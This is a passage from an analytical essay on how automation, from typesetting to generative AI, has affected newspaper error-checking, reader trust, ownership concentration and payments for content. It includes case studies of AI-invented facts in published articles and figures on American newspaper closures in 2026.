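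Corrections rose at the Raleigh News & Observer, fell at the Daily Press in Newport News, Virginia, and showed no difference at the other three newspapers. Across all five, corrections of mathematical mistakes fell from 312 to 259, while corrections of times and dates rose from 151 to 178. If the main loss had been local knowledge, mistakes should have risen more consistently.

The result is somewhat reassuring about shared copy desks. None of the papers appeared to have changed its policy on corrections, which removes one alternative explanation. But the researchers could not assign stories to the two kinds of desk at random, and five papers are too few to show why their experiences differed. A remote editor might also be less likely than a local one to spot a mistake in the next morning's paper and ask for a correction. Because the study compared only local and remote copy editing, it can't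 show what happens when nobody edits the copy.

By 2014 many copy editors were short of time, wherever they worked. ACES's *Research looks at effect of conflicting roles on copy editors* reports a survey in which almost 30 per cent said they frequently could not edit to their own standards, and breaking news regularly pulled them away to post on websites and social media. Where copy desks have closed, reporters now do more of the checking themselves. Center for Journalism Ethics' *As copy desks vanish, ‘the stakes are higher’ for newsrooms* quotes Andy Bechtel, a former copy editor who teaches journalism, on the likely result, which is that stressed and overworked people make more mistakes.

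It is less clear whether readers punish a newspaper for this. Wilson cites experiments by Fred Vultee, of Wayne State University, in which readers could tell edited stories from unedited ones and preferred the edited ones. *Grammar, spelling error rates persist in digital news* (2017) found that basic mistakes remained common in online news but had no straightforward effect on how credible readers considered it. If readers notice bad editing but don't trust the paper much less because of it, a publisher short of money has little immediate reason to pay for good editing.

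### Three AI mistakes and the missing checks

On 18 May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times printed a summer reading list of 15 books, ten of which did not exist. The list credited these ten to real novelists, such as Isabel Allende and Andy Weir, and described their plots.

The list came from a 64-page supplement that King Features, a syndicate owned by Hearst, sold ready-made to newspapers. Its writer, the freelancer Marco Buscaglia, told the news site 404 Media that he had used AI and had failed to check its output. The Sun-Times inserted the supplement without anyone in the newsroom reading it, and without telling readers that an outside company had produced it. The Philadelphia Inquirer also published the list. Readers found the mistake within two days.

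Four people or organisations could have caught it, and looking up 15 titles in a library catalogue takes perhaps a quarter of an hour. The Sun-Times had recently lost about a fifth of its staff to buyouts, and many people blamed the cuts. But the paper's chief executive, Melissa Bell, said that it had long relied on suppliers of such supplements to check them. Small papers had done much the same in the nineteenth century, when they bought columns of features already cast in metal. So the check had long been missing. This had caused little trouble because a human freelancer might misspell an author's name but was unlikely to invent ten novels.

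The Pakistani newspaper Dawn made a different mistake in November 2025, when it printed a business story about car sales that ended with a chatbot's offer to write a snappier version for the front page. Dawn apologised and said that someone had edited the story with AI, against the paper's policy. Anyone who read the last paragraph would have removed it. In a composing room, at least one person would have had to read it to set it in type and make it fit the page.

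In the third case, USA Today Co.'s chatbot, DeeperDive, replaced a murder suspect's name with a reporter's in a summary that no editor had read first. The NewsGuild, which reported the mistake and is campaigning against the tool, says its members have caught many other invented facts. This mistake probably happened because a reporter's name appears at the top of every story about the crime, and a model that links names to events can link the wrong one. In 2024, Microsoft's chatbot similarly described the German court reporter Martin Bernklau as the perpetrator of crimes he had covered.

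An editor who knew the reporter would have caught the mistake instantly. But a check on a chatbot's answers probably has to be automatic. For instance, a program could compare every name in the summary with that person's role in the original article. A later correction comes too late for the first reader, and perhaps too late to keep the reporter from suing.

### Why invented facts get past editors

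Of the effects of automating typesetting, the loss of checking applies most directly to AI-written journalism. In both cases, the publisher saved the cost of a step but lost the attention people gave the story while doing it. A typesetter's mistakes, such as turning 1963 into 1693 or dropping a line, usually looked wrong, but a generative model's mistakes appear in the same fluent prose as the rest of the story.

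Mistakes made by templates were closer to typesetting errors, because they were easy to spot. In August 2023 the Columbus Dispatch, a Gannett paper, published machine-written reports of school sports in which the software had left the placeholders for the teams' mascots unfilled. Readers laughed, and the company suspended the experiment. The mistake embarrassed the paper badly but misled nobody about who had won. But an invented quotation looks just like a real one, so an editor has no reason to stop at it, and each reader catches a smaller share of the mistakes.

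From November 2022 the technology site CNET published 77 articles, mostly explaining personal finance, that software had drafted and editors had reviewed. After another site pointed out mistakes, CNET checked all the articles and corrected 41. Most of the corrections were minor, but one article had stated that $10,000 saved at 3 per cent interest would earn $10,300 in a year, when it would earn $300. Current models would rarely make that mistake, but the case shows that human review can let errors through. An editor could easily miss this one because the sentence is grammatical, contains the right digits and sounds familiar.

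Bloomberg reported better results with a narrower task. In early 2025 it began putting AI summaries above its articles, and journalists could correct or remove the summaries. By the end of March it had corrected at least three dozen. The company said that 99 per cent met its standards. That is a good rate, but a newsroom publishing 100 summaries a day would still need to fix about one a day, and would have to read all of them to find it.

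Checking AI drafts takes time, which publishers may forget to count. In the invented newsroom used earlier to estimate job losses, AI saved 1.6 hours, or 96 minutes, on each story. If someone has to compare 20 names, numbers and quotations in each draft with the reporter's notes, at two minutes each, that takes 40 minutes and reduces the saving to 56. A publisher that has already cut staff as if it saved the full 96 minutes has left no time for this checking. Copy editors had the same problem when pagination gave them new work without lengthening their shifts.

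The reporter who took the notes can check a draft fastest. That may explain why Cleveland.com has printed no AI mistakes, if its managers are right, while the Sun-Times printed ten in one list. Cleveland.com's reporters know what their sources said, and their names go on the stories. Nobody had gathered the information for the Sun-Times list, so nobody involved could check it from their own reporting.

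### What readers make of an AI label

In experiments, readers tend to rate news lower when they learn that AI wrote it. Dodds and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which people were more likely to consider AI-generated headlines inaccurate than human-written ones, whether or not the headlines were true. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed headlines to nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling a headline as AI-generated reduced both belief in it and willingness to share it, even when the headline was true or a person had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling it false.

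This seems to be because people imagine a machine working alone. In a second experiment, Altay and Gilardi explained what the label meant, and readers were not put off when AI had only helped a journalist. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey of six countries, people were also more comfortable with news when humans did more of the work: 12 per cent were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, 21 per cent with news made mostly by AI under human oversight, 43 per cent with news made mostly by a person with AI's help, and 62 per cent with news made by people alone.

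Toff and Simon (2025), in *"Or They Could Just Not Use It?"*, showed almost 1,500 Americans news articles written by AI, and told only some of the readers that AI had written them. Those who were told trusted the news organisation less, even though they did not consider the articles less accurate or fair. Trust fell most among people who already trusted the news and knew how journalism works, who are also a newspaper's most likely subscribers. Listing each article's sources removed most of the effect.

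These results give publishers an incentive to hide their use of AI. Readers react to the label, and they can't easily see the mistakes. A newspaper that discloses its use of AI loses some trust immediately, while one that hides it loses none until somebody finds out. This may be one reason so few newspapers disclose it. Listing sources seems better than a label alone, because it gives readers something reassuring they can check and is hard to do for an article that has no sources.

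*GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2025) reports what real subscribers did, whereas survey experiments measure what people say about an article they did not choose to read. The Süddeutsche Zeitung, a German daily, collaborated on the study, and some of its readers were given a quiz on telling real photographs from AI-generated ones. Readers who took the quiz trusted news in general less, including the Süddeutsche's. But they visited its site about 2.5 per cent more often in the following days, and five months later they were slightly more likely to still be subscribers. When people realise how hard it is to recognise a fake, they value a source they consider careful more highly.

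This is the best evidence that checking could pay for itself in an age of AI. But it comes from a national paper with a strong reputation, and the fakes in the quiz came from elsewhere. Readers might well have reacted differently if they had found invented facts in the Süddeutsche itself.

### Stories that AI helped to find

AI has produced some of its best results in newspapers by helping reporters search source material, while people wrote the articles. In 2024 The New York Times obtained more than 400 hours of recordings of meetings held by a group that promoted claims of election fraud. Software transcribed them into nearly five million words. One person reading 200 words a minute would need more than 400 hours, or ten working weeks, to read the transcripts. Reporters used language models to search them for subjects and speakers of interest, then reviewed the passages themselves before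 using any.

The Invisible Institute, a nonprofit journalism group in Chicago, used an older kind of machine learning to search the city's police misconduct files. Volunteers read and labelled a sample of complaints, and a program trained on their labels searched the rest. The program found 54 allegations, hidden by the official categories, about how officers had handled missing-person cases. Reporters followed up by talking to families and examining documents. The resulting series, produced with City Bureau, another nonprofit newsroom, won a Pulitzer Prize in 2024.

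Some mistakes are acceptable in a search of this kind but not in an article. Suppose 100 of 10,000 documents matter to a story, and a model picks out 300, including 90 of those 100. The reporter reads 300 documents instead of 10,000 and discards the 210 false leads, so they never reach the paper. Missing the other ten is a loss, but without the model the reporter would probably have read none of them. The danger is that someone treats the result as a complete count and writes that there were only 90 cases.

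CalMatters, a nonprofit that covers California's state government, uses software to monitor the legislature continuously. Its Digital Democracy database transcribes hearings and records every vote, and software alerts reporters to anything unusual. No newsroom could afford to send someone to all of those hearings. In 2024 its reporters used the data to show how lawmakers quietly kill bills by not voting on them. Across more than a million votes since 2017, Democratic legislators had cast "no" votes less than 1 per cent of the time. A reporter at any single hearing would have seen only a few lawmakers fail to vote, which would not have been enough for a story.

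Machine translation has also widened coverage. Le Monde's English edition, which began in 2022, publishes dozens of articles a day. Software produces the first translation, a professional translator revises it, and an editor at the paper reads the result. The software makes the edition affordable, and people still check the translations because the publisher planned and paid for that work.

In all these cases, a journalist could check the software's output against an existing recording, complaint, vote or article. The method is less useful to a newspaper with no reporter to follow up a lead, such as one that receives an alert about a suspicious vote but has laid off the person who would have called the council member.

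### Could software replace the lost proofreaders?

AI can also do proofreaders' work. Current models can list every name, number and quotation in a draft and compare each with the reporter's notes, a transcript or the council's minutes, without the fatigue that affects human proofreaders late in a long shift. Newspapers dropped proofreaders and cut copy desks to save wages, but that reason hardly applies to a check that costs a few cents.

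Such a check works best when it relies on something outside the model. If a newsroom asks a model whether the books it just recommended exist, the model may confidently repeat its mistake, in which case the second reading in the earlier formula catches almost nothing. Software that has to find each title in a library catalogue will catch all ten invented books. A program can also check a quotation word for word against a recording, if the reporter made one.

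A newspaper also has to check everything it prints. In May 2025, any of several people could have checked the Sun-Times's reading list with free search engines and library catalogues. The supplement reached readers because nobody at the paper thought it was their job to read it.

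## Does automation put newspapers in fewer hands?

Cheaper production lets a small newspaper cover its costs with fewer readers. Yet most American cities lost their second daily during the twentieth century, and chains bought most of the remaining papers. Advertising and tax explain more of this than typesetting machines do. Generative AI could affect ownership more than the earlier machines did, because the companies that supply it also compete with newspapers for readers.

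### How many subscribers does a newspaper need?

Let F be a newspaper's first-copy cost for a year, and let m be the margin on each subscriber, meaning what the subscriber brings in (including advertising) minus the cost of printing and delivering their copies. The paper breaks even when the number of subscribers is

n = F / m.

A hypothetical paper with a first-copy cost of $10 million and a margin of $100 per subscriber needs 100,000 subscribers to break even. If a machine cuts the first-copy cost to $7 million, the paper needs only 70,000. A city with 150,000 subscribers could support one such paper at the old cost, and two at the new cost if they split the readers evenly.

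But if the two papers compete on price and the margin falls to $90, each needs almost 78,000 subscribers, and the city can no longer support both.

A chain can pay for some of the work once and use it in all its papers. If S is the part of the first-copy cost that papers can share, and k is the number of papers in the chain, each paper breaks even at

n = (F − S + S/k) / m.

Suppose a chain owns ten papers like the invented one. Before the machine, each paper sets its own type, and they can share only $1 million of costs, such as national features. Afterwards, a single editing centre can serve all ten, so they can share $4 million.

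| | First-copy cost | Part a chain can share | Subscribers an independent paper needs | Subscribers a chain paper needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the machine | $10 million | $1 million | 100,000 | 91,000 |
| After the machine | $7 million | $4 million | 70,000 | 34,000 |

The machine helps the independent paper but helps the chain more. If the two compete in one city with 70,000 subscribers each, the independent just breaks even. The chain could cut its annual subscription by $50 and still make a small profit. If the independent matched that cut, it would lose $3.5 million a year.

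Where a paper has no local rival, a chain can still outbid a local buyer for it because the chain would earn more from owning it. After automation, the invented paper with 100,000 subscribers earns an independent owner $3 million a year and the chain $6.6 million. The chain's advantage depends on S, and the historical evidence suggests that S was smaller than chains claimed.

### Small papers bought offset presses first

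Photographic typesetting and offset printing spread together from the early 1960s. As Genesove explains, the new typesetting cut the cost of producing the first copy, while offset printing added to the cost of every copy. The combination therefore suited papers with few readers. Offset presses were also too slow for a big daily in 1960, when they printed at most 12,000 copies an hour. By 1970 they could print 60,000, but a new letterpress machine could print 80,000.

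About 6 per cent of American dailies used offset in 1964, and two-thirds did by 1977. A paper selling 100,000 copies typically switched about six years later than one selling 10,000. Chains on the whole switched no earlier or later than other owners, which suggests that independents could generally afford a press.

In cities with two competing dailies, however, the smaller paper switched about four years after the larger one. Offset printed better pictures, so the larger paper may have hurried to install it to win over some of its rival's readers and advertisers, leaving the rival less to gain by following. Or the smaller paper may have expected to close soon and seen no point in buying a press that would last at least 15 years.

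Genesove tested the second explanation by looking at papers whose rivals had closed. Their own future was now more secure, so under this explanation they should have become more willing to buy a press. If anything, they became less willing, which better fits the idea of a race between rivals. The estimate is imprecise, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that a machine suited to small papers in general could still strengthen the bigger paper in a particular city.

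In *Economies of Scale and the New Technology of Daily Newspapers*, Norton and Norton (1986) looked at which sizes of newspaper did well between 1964 and 1981. Papers selling 10,000 to 100,000 copies grew in number and in share of national circulation. Papers selling fewer than 5,000 declined, as did those selling between 250,000 and 500,000. The largest papers also gained share, which is hard to explain by cheaper typesetting.

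They also cite an estimate that the new technology cut the circulation a new daily needed to be viable from about 250,000 to about 75,000, a much bigger fall than in the invented example. Yet new papers don't seem to account for the gains of the middle-sized group. Cheaper production mostly helped existing papers, and cities with one daily usually continued to have only one.

### Why most cities lost their second newspaper

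The figures below come from *Why Are There So Few (and Fewer and Fewer) Two-Newspaper Towns?* (Genesove, 2004), which takes them from an earlier book on newspaper competition.

| Year | Cities with a daily | Cities with rival dailies | Share with rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1880 | 389 | 239 | 61% |
| 1909–10 | 1,207 | 689 | 57% |
| 1920 | 1,295 | 552 | 43% |
| 1930 | 1,402 | 288 | 21% |
| 1940 | 1,426 | 181 | 13% |
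| 1960 | 1,461 | 61 | 4% |
| 1986 | 1,513 | 28 | 2% |

The number of cities with rival dailies nearly tripled while newspapers were adopting the Linotype. It then fell by almost three-quarters between 1910 and 1940, well before computers set any type. So computers can't have caused most of the decline, and the Linotype is an unlikely cause unless its effects took twenty years to appear.

Could some other rise in fixed costs have been responsible? Genesove has a neat way of ruling this out. Suppose each paper earns w(N) per resident, before fixed costs, when N papers compete in a county. The Nth paper then breaks even when the county's population reaches

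S_N = F / w(N).

Here S_N is a population and has nothing to do with the shared cost in the chain example. Dividing the threshold for a second paper by the threshold for a first gives

S₂ / S₁ = w(1) / w(2).

The ratio between the two thresholds does not depend on the fixed cost F, because a change in first-copy costs moves both thresholds by the same percentage.

In 1923 a county needed about 30,000 people to have an even chance of supporting one newspaper company, and about 69,000 to support two. By 1980 the first figure had risen only to 35,000, while the second had reached 265,000, so the ratio between them had grown from 2.3 to 7.6. Genesove's other estimation methods put the 1980 threshold for two companies higher still. Something had made it harder for two papers to coexist, without making it much harder for one to survive alone.

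Much of the decline in newspaper competition came too early for radio or television to explain it. Radio became a serious advertising medium only in the late 1920s, and by 1930 about a third of the counties with competing papers in 1923 had lost that competition. Newspaper advertising also kept growing, from $27 per person in 1923 to $79 in 1980 after inflation. In *Economic effects of media concentration*, Dertouzos and Trautman (1990) studied 129 newspaper companies and found no detectable effect of broadcasters on the demand for newspapers or their advertising, though they could have missed a small one.

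Genesove tentatively favours an explanation based on advertising. Advertisers want to reach many readers, and readers like a paper with plenty of advertisements, so a paper that gets ahead tends to pull further ahead. Two evenly matched papers can survive for a long time, but they would always earn more by merging, and a monopoly paper has no reason to split. Over several decades, this is enough to turn most two-paper cities into one-paper cities, even without new machines or rival media.

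Automation at most slowed the decline in competition between local daily newspapers. Computers cut first-copy costs from the 1960s onwards, which should have made a second paper easier to sustain, but the number of cities with rival dailies still halved between 1960 and 1986.

### Why chains bought so many papers

Chains can reduce the number of owners without reducing local competition, as when one company buys the only paper in each of ten cities. Genesove counts 31 chains averaging five papers each in 1923, 109 averaging 5.5 in 1960, and 168 averaging 6.3 in 1976, or roughly 155, 600 and 1,060 papers in total. By 1982 about 70 per cent of American newspaper companies were subsidiaries of larger corporations, according to *Newspaper groups* (Dertouzos and Thorpe, 1982).

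The computers that arrived in the same years probably don't explain the growth of chains, which had already roughly quadrupled their holdings by 1960. Dertouzos and Trautman also found little sign that chains ran newspapers more cheaply. They examined whether chains had lower production costs, shared features and national news among their papers at lower cost, or paid less for newsprint and ink. A newspaper's costs per copy did fall as it grew, but belonging to a chain made no detectable difference once other things were equal.

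In the invented example's terms, S was small. A likely reason is that newspapers could share work without having a common owner. An independent paper could buy national news from the Associated Press and comics from a syndicate, both of which spread their costs over hundreds of customers.

Newspaper companies argued that groups of neighbouring papers were different because the papers could share printing and reporting (Martin, 2001, *A Study of How a Strategy Creating Clusters of Commonly-Owned Newspapers*). That is plausible, since one reporter can cover a county court for two nearby papers but not for papers in Ohio and Florida. An average over all chains could hide this kind of saving.

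Taxes better explain why families sold their newspapers. Dertouzos (1980), in *Testimony before the Subcommittee on General Oversight and Minority Enterprise*, told Congress that tax advantages, more than lower costs, might explain the growth of chains. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Chain buyouts of family papers*, many owning families had reached their third or fourth generation by the 1960s and faced estate taxes of millions of dollars. They could sell shares to the public or sell the paper to a chain. Chains could avoid tax on their profits by spending them on more newspapers. AJR's *The Newspaper Business* adds that families often sold before the owner died because the tax on a sale was usually much lower than on an inheritance.

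The heirs' tax bill depended on what buyers would pay for the paper. At a tax rate of one-half, heirs to a paper worth ten times its annual profit would owe five years' profit, which a family might borrow. If the paper were worth thirty times its profit, they would owe fifteen years' profit. So chains that bid up the price of newspapers also made it harder for families to keep them.

Automation could have contributed to this. A buyer who expected to eliminate the composing room's jobs would pay more for each dollar of current profit than a family with no such plan. Neiva (1996), in *Chain Building*, names technology, labour and regulation together as forces behind the change in ownership, and the tax calculation shows one way they might have combined. Still, the profits that attracted investors came mainly from local monopolies, which predated the computers.

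### The British newspapers launched after 1986

The British case is closer to an experiment, because the print unions had kept production costs high at national newspapers and then quite suddenly lost the power to do so. Eddy Shah's newspaper Today appeared in March 1986, just after the move to Wapping, and other new papers soon followed.

| National title | Launched | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
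| Today | March 1986 | Closed November 1995 |
| Sunday Sport | September 1986 | Still in print in the mid-2020s |
| The Independent | October 1986 | Stopped printing March 2016, continues online |
| News on Sunday | April 1987 | Closed November 1987 |
| The Post | November 1988 | Closed December 1988 |
| The Sunday Correspondent | September 1989 | Closed November 1990 |
| The Independent on Sunday | January 1990 | Stopped printing March 2016 |
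| The European | May 1990 | Closed December 1998 |

Eight new national titles appeared in just over four years, in a country that had seen very few in the previous decades. The break-even argument was right on this point. The Independent, founded by three journalists from the Daily Telegraph, hired other companies' presses instead of buying its own and sold around 400,000 copies a day at its peak.

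Three of the eight new papers closed within about fourteen months, and the only one still in print decades later was a tabloid better known for pin-ups and invented stories than for news. Some of the papers were bad or short of capital. But they also had to compete with established papers that had cut their own costs, which the first version of the break-even calculation leaves out. In September 1993 The Times reduced its price from 45p to 30p, and The Independent, which had no rich parent company, lost readers it needed. Even Today, which had started the wave of new papers, had by then belonged for six years to Rupert Murdoch's company, the largest existing owner.

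### Who owns American newspapers in 2026?

In the fourteen months to August 2026, 170 American newspapers closed or merged, according to the Local News Initiative. About 5,400 remain, down from almost 9,000 in 2004, and nearly 900 of the remaining papers are dailies. The number of counties with no local news source rose by 26 to 238.

Fischer (2026), in *Local TV's chokehold makes newspapers look competitive*, puts the previous year's closures at 148, which makes the increase about 15 per cent. Axios' *Independent newspapers disappear as private investment firms take over* (2025) reported 136 at the time, which would make the increase 25 per cent. Researchers probably learned of some closures late, so the count for 2026 may also grow.

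The ten largest owners hold less than a quarter of the papers and accounted for less than a tenth of the closures. If those shares were exactly a quarter and a tenth, a paper owned by one of the ten was about a third as likely to close as any other paper. More than 40 per cent of closures came from midsize private chains and about a third from smaller independent owners. A year earlier, half of the closures came from owners with five papers or fewer.

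Closures of this kind only slightly increase the big chains' share of the remaining papers. If the ten largest chains had owned 24 per cent of 5,570 papers and lost 17 of the 170 that closed, their share would have risen to about 24.4 per cent. Sales can shift ownership much faster. About 425 papers, or roughly one in thirteen, changed hands during the year.

Local television is far more concentrated, with its ten largest owners controlling 75 per cent of the country's 678 commercial newsrooms. Newspaper ownership looks dispersed by comparison, partly because it is measured by counting titles, and most American newspapers are weeklies, many with few readers. AJR's figures for the mid-1990s measured daily circulation instead, and the 15 largest chains held 53 per cent of it, up from 49 per cent ten years before. A share of titles can't be compared with a share of circulation, so the low share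 for 2026 doesn't mean that chains have retreated.

The closures are hard to blame on AI. The Local News Initiative points to falling revenue, more expensive fuel and the price of newsprint, which only one company still made in the United States by April. A small weekly can't use a language model to avoid these costs unless it gives up print.

### Does AI favour chains or small publishers?

A small paper can afford AI more easily than it could afford earlier machines. Publishers had to pay for a Linotype or an editing system up front. A language model costs a monthly fee or a few cents per article, and an independent weekly can use the same model as a chain like McClatchy. AI also writes software, so a publisher no longer needs a department of programmers to build its own tools.

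This is unlikely to save many small papers. For example, a weekly with a first-copy cost of $200,000 a year and a margin of $100 per subscriber would need 2,000 subscribers. If AI cut that cost by $30,000, the paper would need 1,700. But if its income fell by 5 per cent a year, as analysts expect for the industry in 2026, the decline would cancel out the saving in a little over three years. That may or may not be long enough for an owner to find a buyer or build up a website.

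Southern Illinois needs more local reporting but has few reporters and little money for it. Thirty papers closed across the state in the fourteen months, including more than a dozen that Paddock Publications shut in June. The Southern Illinoisan has three news reporters for an area the size of Massachusetts and New Jersey combined. Software that followed streamed council meetings could help those three a good deal. But Molly Parker, a former reporter there, says nobody routinely gets to the outlying counties any more. The new nonprofit meant to cover them, Southern Illinois Source, started with a $100,000 grant and a plan to employ students and freelancers.

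Medill's researchers identified 287 news start-ups between 2022 and 2026, 75 of them in the latest year. Most are digital, and most are in cities, where there are more subscribers and donors. Cheap AI should have brought some start-ups to poor rural counties by now if production cost had been the main obstacle to local news there. The counts don't show how many of the start-ups depend on AI, so AI may have helped in places that could already support a newsroom.

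Chains gain from AI in a way that independents can't easily copy. A syndicate could always sell one article to a hundred papers, but someone had to rewrite it for each town. A model can do that rewriting for every paper in a chain, which raises S, the part of the cost that papers can share. This also gives the owner a reason to run the papers alike. AI use already varies more clearly by owner than by size.

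Chains can share only some articles among their papers. Readers in Fresno have little use for news about Miami's city commission, however well a model rewrites it. Evergreen material such as recipes and product reviews is easier to share, so chains have the greatest advantage in the articles that are losing the most readers to AI answers. My guess is that AI will help chains cut costs for some years but not win readers from a good local paper, where one exists.

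Noam (2005), in *Bad news for news*, predicted something close to this. News is expensive to create and almost free to copy, so competition drives prices below cost, companies fail or merge, and then a new technology lets in more competitors. Noam expected the internet to produce many tiny outlets but more concentration overall, because a few large "integrators" would select and bundle news from specialist suppliers. Most newspapers would be reduced to supplying the integrators with local information. In the same exchange, the law professor Richard Epstein expected niche publications to take readers from general ones, and saw little to regret in that. The start-ups fit both forecasts, though the companies that now look most like integrators are AI companies.

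### When the supplier also answers readers

The Linotype's manufacturer sold machines and spare parts and never published a newspaper. In its early years, a group of newspaper publishers, including Whitelaw Reid, controlled the company. Publishers could complain about its prices but had no reason to fear that it would take their readers.

An AI company, by contrast, can supply a newspaper and also compete with it for readers. Cleveland.com drafts articles with a version of ChatGPT, and someone in Cleveland who wants to know what happened at city hall can ask ChatGPT instead of visiting the site. The newspaper pays OpenAI for help writing the story, and the reader may pay it for a summary. OpenAI's models also learned to write partly from newspaper archives.

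For drafting, a publisher can buy a good model from any of several companies or download another and run it independently. Switching models is far easier than replacing a room full of Linotypes. A newspaper that has dismissed its writers would find it hard to work without any model, but it needn't depend on a particular one.

Publishers cannot choose where their readers ask questions. When Google introduced AI summaries in its search results, a newspaper could keep its articles out of them only by giving up the text excerpts that attract readers in ordinary results. In January 2026 Britain's competition regulator proposed making Google offer a separate opt-out. This would only partly help a single newspaper, because a summary can draw on a competitor's account of the same event. The opt-out would be most useful to a paper with no competitor, such as the only one in a rural county, but its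 readers ask too few questions to give it much leverage.

### Who gets paid for newspaper articles?

Some AI companies pay publishers for the right to use their articles to train models, answer questions, or both. The main newspaper agreements have gone to large publishers.

| Publisher | AI company | Announced | Reported value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press | OpenAI | July 2023 | Not disclosed |
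| Axel Springer | OpenAI | December 2023 | Tens of millions of euros |
| News Corp | OpenAI | May 2024 | More than $250 million over five years |
| The Washington Post | OpenAI | April 2025 | Not disclosed |
| The New York Times | Amazon | May 2025 | $20 million to $25 million a year |

The sums are small compared with the publishers' other income. The Amazon agreement is worth about 1 per cent of the Times's annual revenue, and News Corp's agreement is worth roughly half of 1 per cent of its own. The money is welcome because it costs almost nothing to earn, but it wouldn't replace a serious loss of subscribers.

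Local papers usually get much less, or nothing. Chains can negotiate for all their titles at once. Lee Enterprises and Gannett (now USA Today Co.), for example, both made agreements with Perplexity, whose AI search engine shares some advertising revenue with publishers. An independent weekly has nobody to negotiate for it. In February 2026 Microsoft opened a marketplace that pays publishers, and is meant to include small ones, according to how much AI products use their work. If 20,000 people in a town each asked two questions a month that an AI answered from the local paper, and the paper received one cent per answer, it would earn $4,800 a year, which is less than two months' pay for a reporter.

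Licensing payments go to the publisher, and journalists get a share only if a contract or local law gives them one. Le Monde has agreed to give its journalists a quarter of this income. Licensing therefore increases the advantage of owning a large archive, and old archives belong mostly to companies that bought up old newspapers.

### What the courts have decided

American copyright law allows some copying without permission as "fair use", and judges weigh, among other things, whether the copy harms the market for the original. In three 2025 decisions, they applied this to AI in different ways.

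In February a federal judge ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had used Thomson Reuters's summaries of court decisions to build a competing legal search tool. The judge rejected Ross's fair use defense, and Ross appealed. In June another judge held that training Anthropic's models on books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle the case. Two days after the Anthropic ruling, a third judge found for Meta because the authors suing it had not proved that its models hurt their sales. He added that authors with better evidence might often win if AI flooded the market with competing works.

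None of these cases involved newspapers, which may be better placed than novelists to prove harm. A chatbot's answer about yesterday's council vote can easily replace the article, whereas few people skip a novel because a chatbot has summarised it. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and in April 2025 a judge allowed its main copyright claims to proceed. The Times spent $10.8 million on AI litigation in 2024. No local paper could afford that, so small publishers depend on large ones to establish what the law is, but the large ones can settle on terms that cover only themselves.

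European courts have also disagreed. In November 2025 the High Court in London held that an image-making model was not itself an unlawful copy of the photographs used to train it, because it did not store them. A week later, a Munich court found that OpenAI's models had memorised German song lyrics and that this infringed copyright.

Even if publishers kept winning in court, others could still use their reporting, because copyright protects the wording of an article and not the facts in it. The Supreme Court gave newspapers slightly more protection in 1918, when it stopped the International News Service from rewriting fresh war news from Associated Press reports and selling it to rival papers. That doctrine now survives in only a few states and in a narrow form. An AI company can probably report the result of a council vote legally, in its own words, a few minutes after the only journalist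 in the room has published it.
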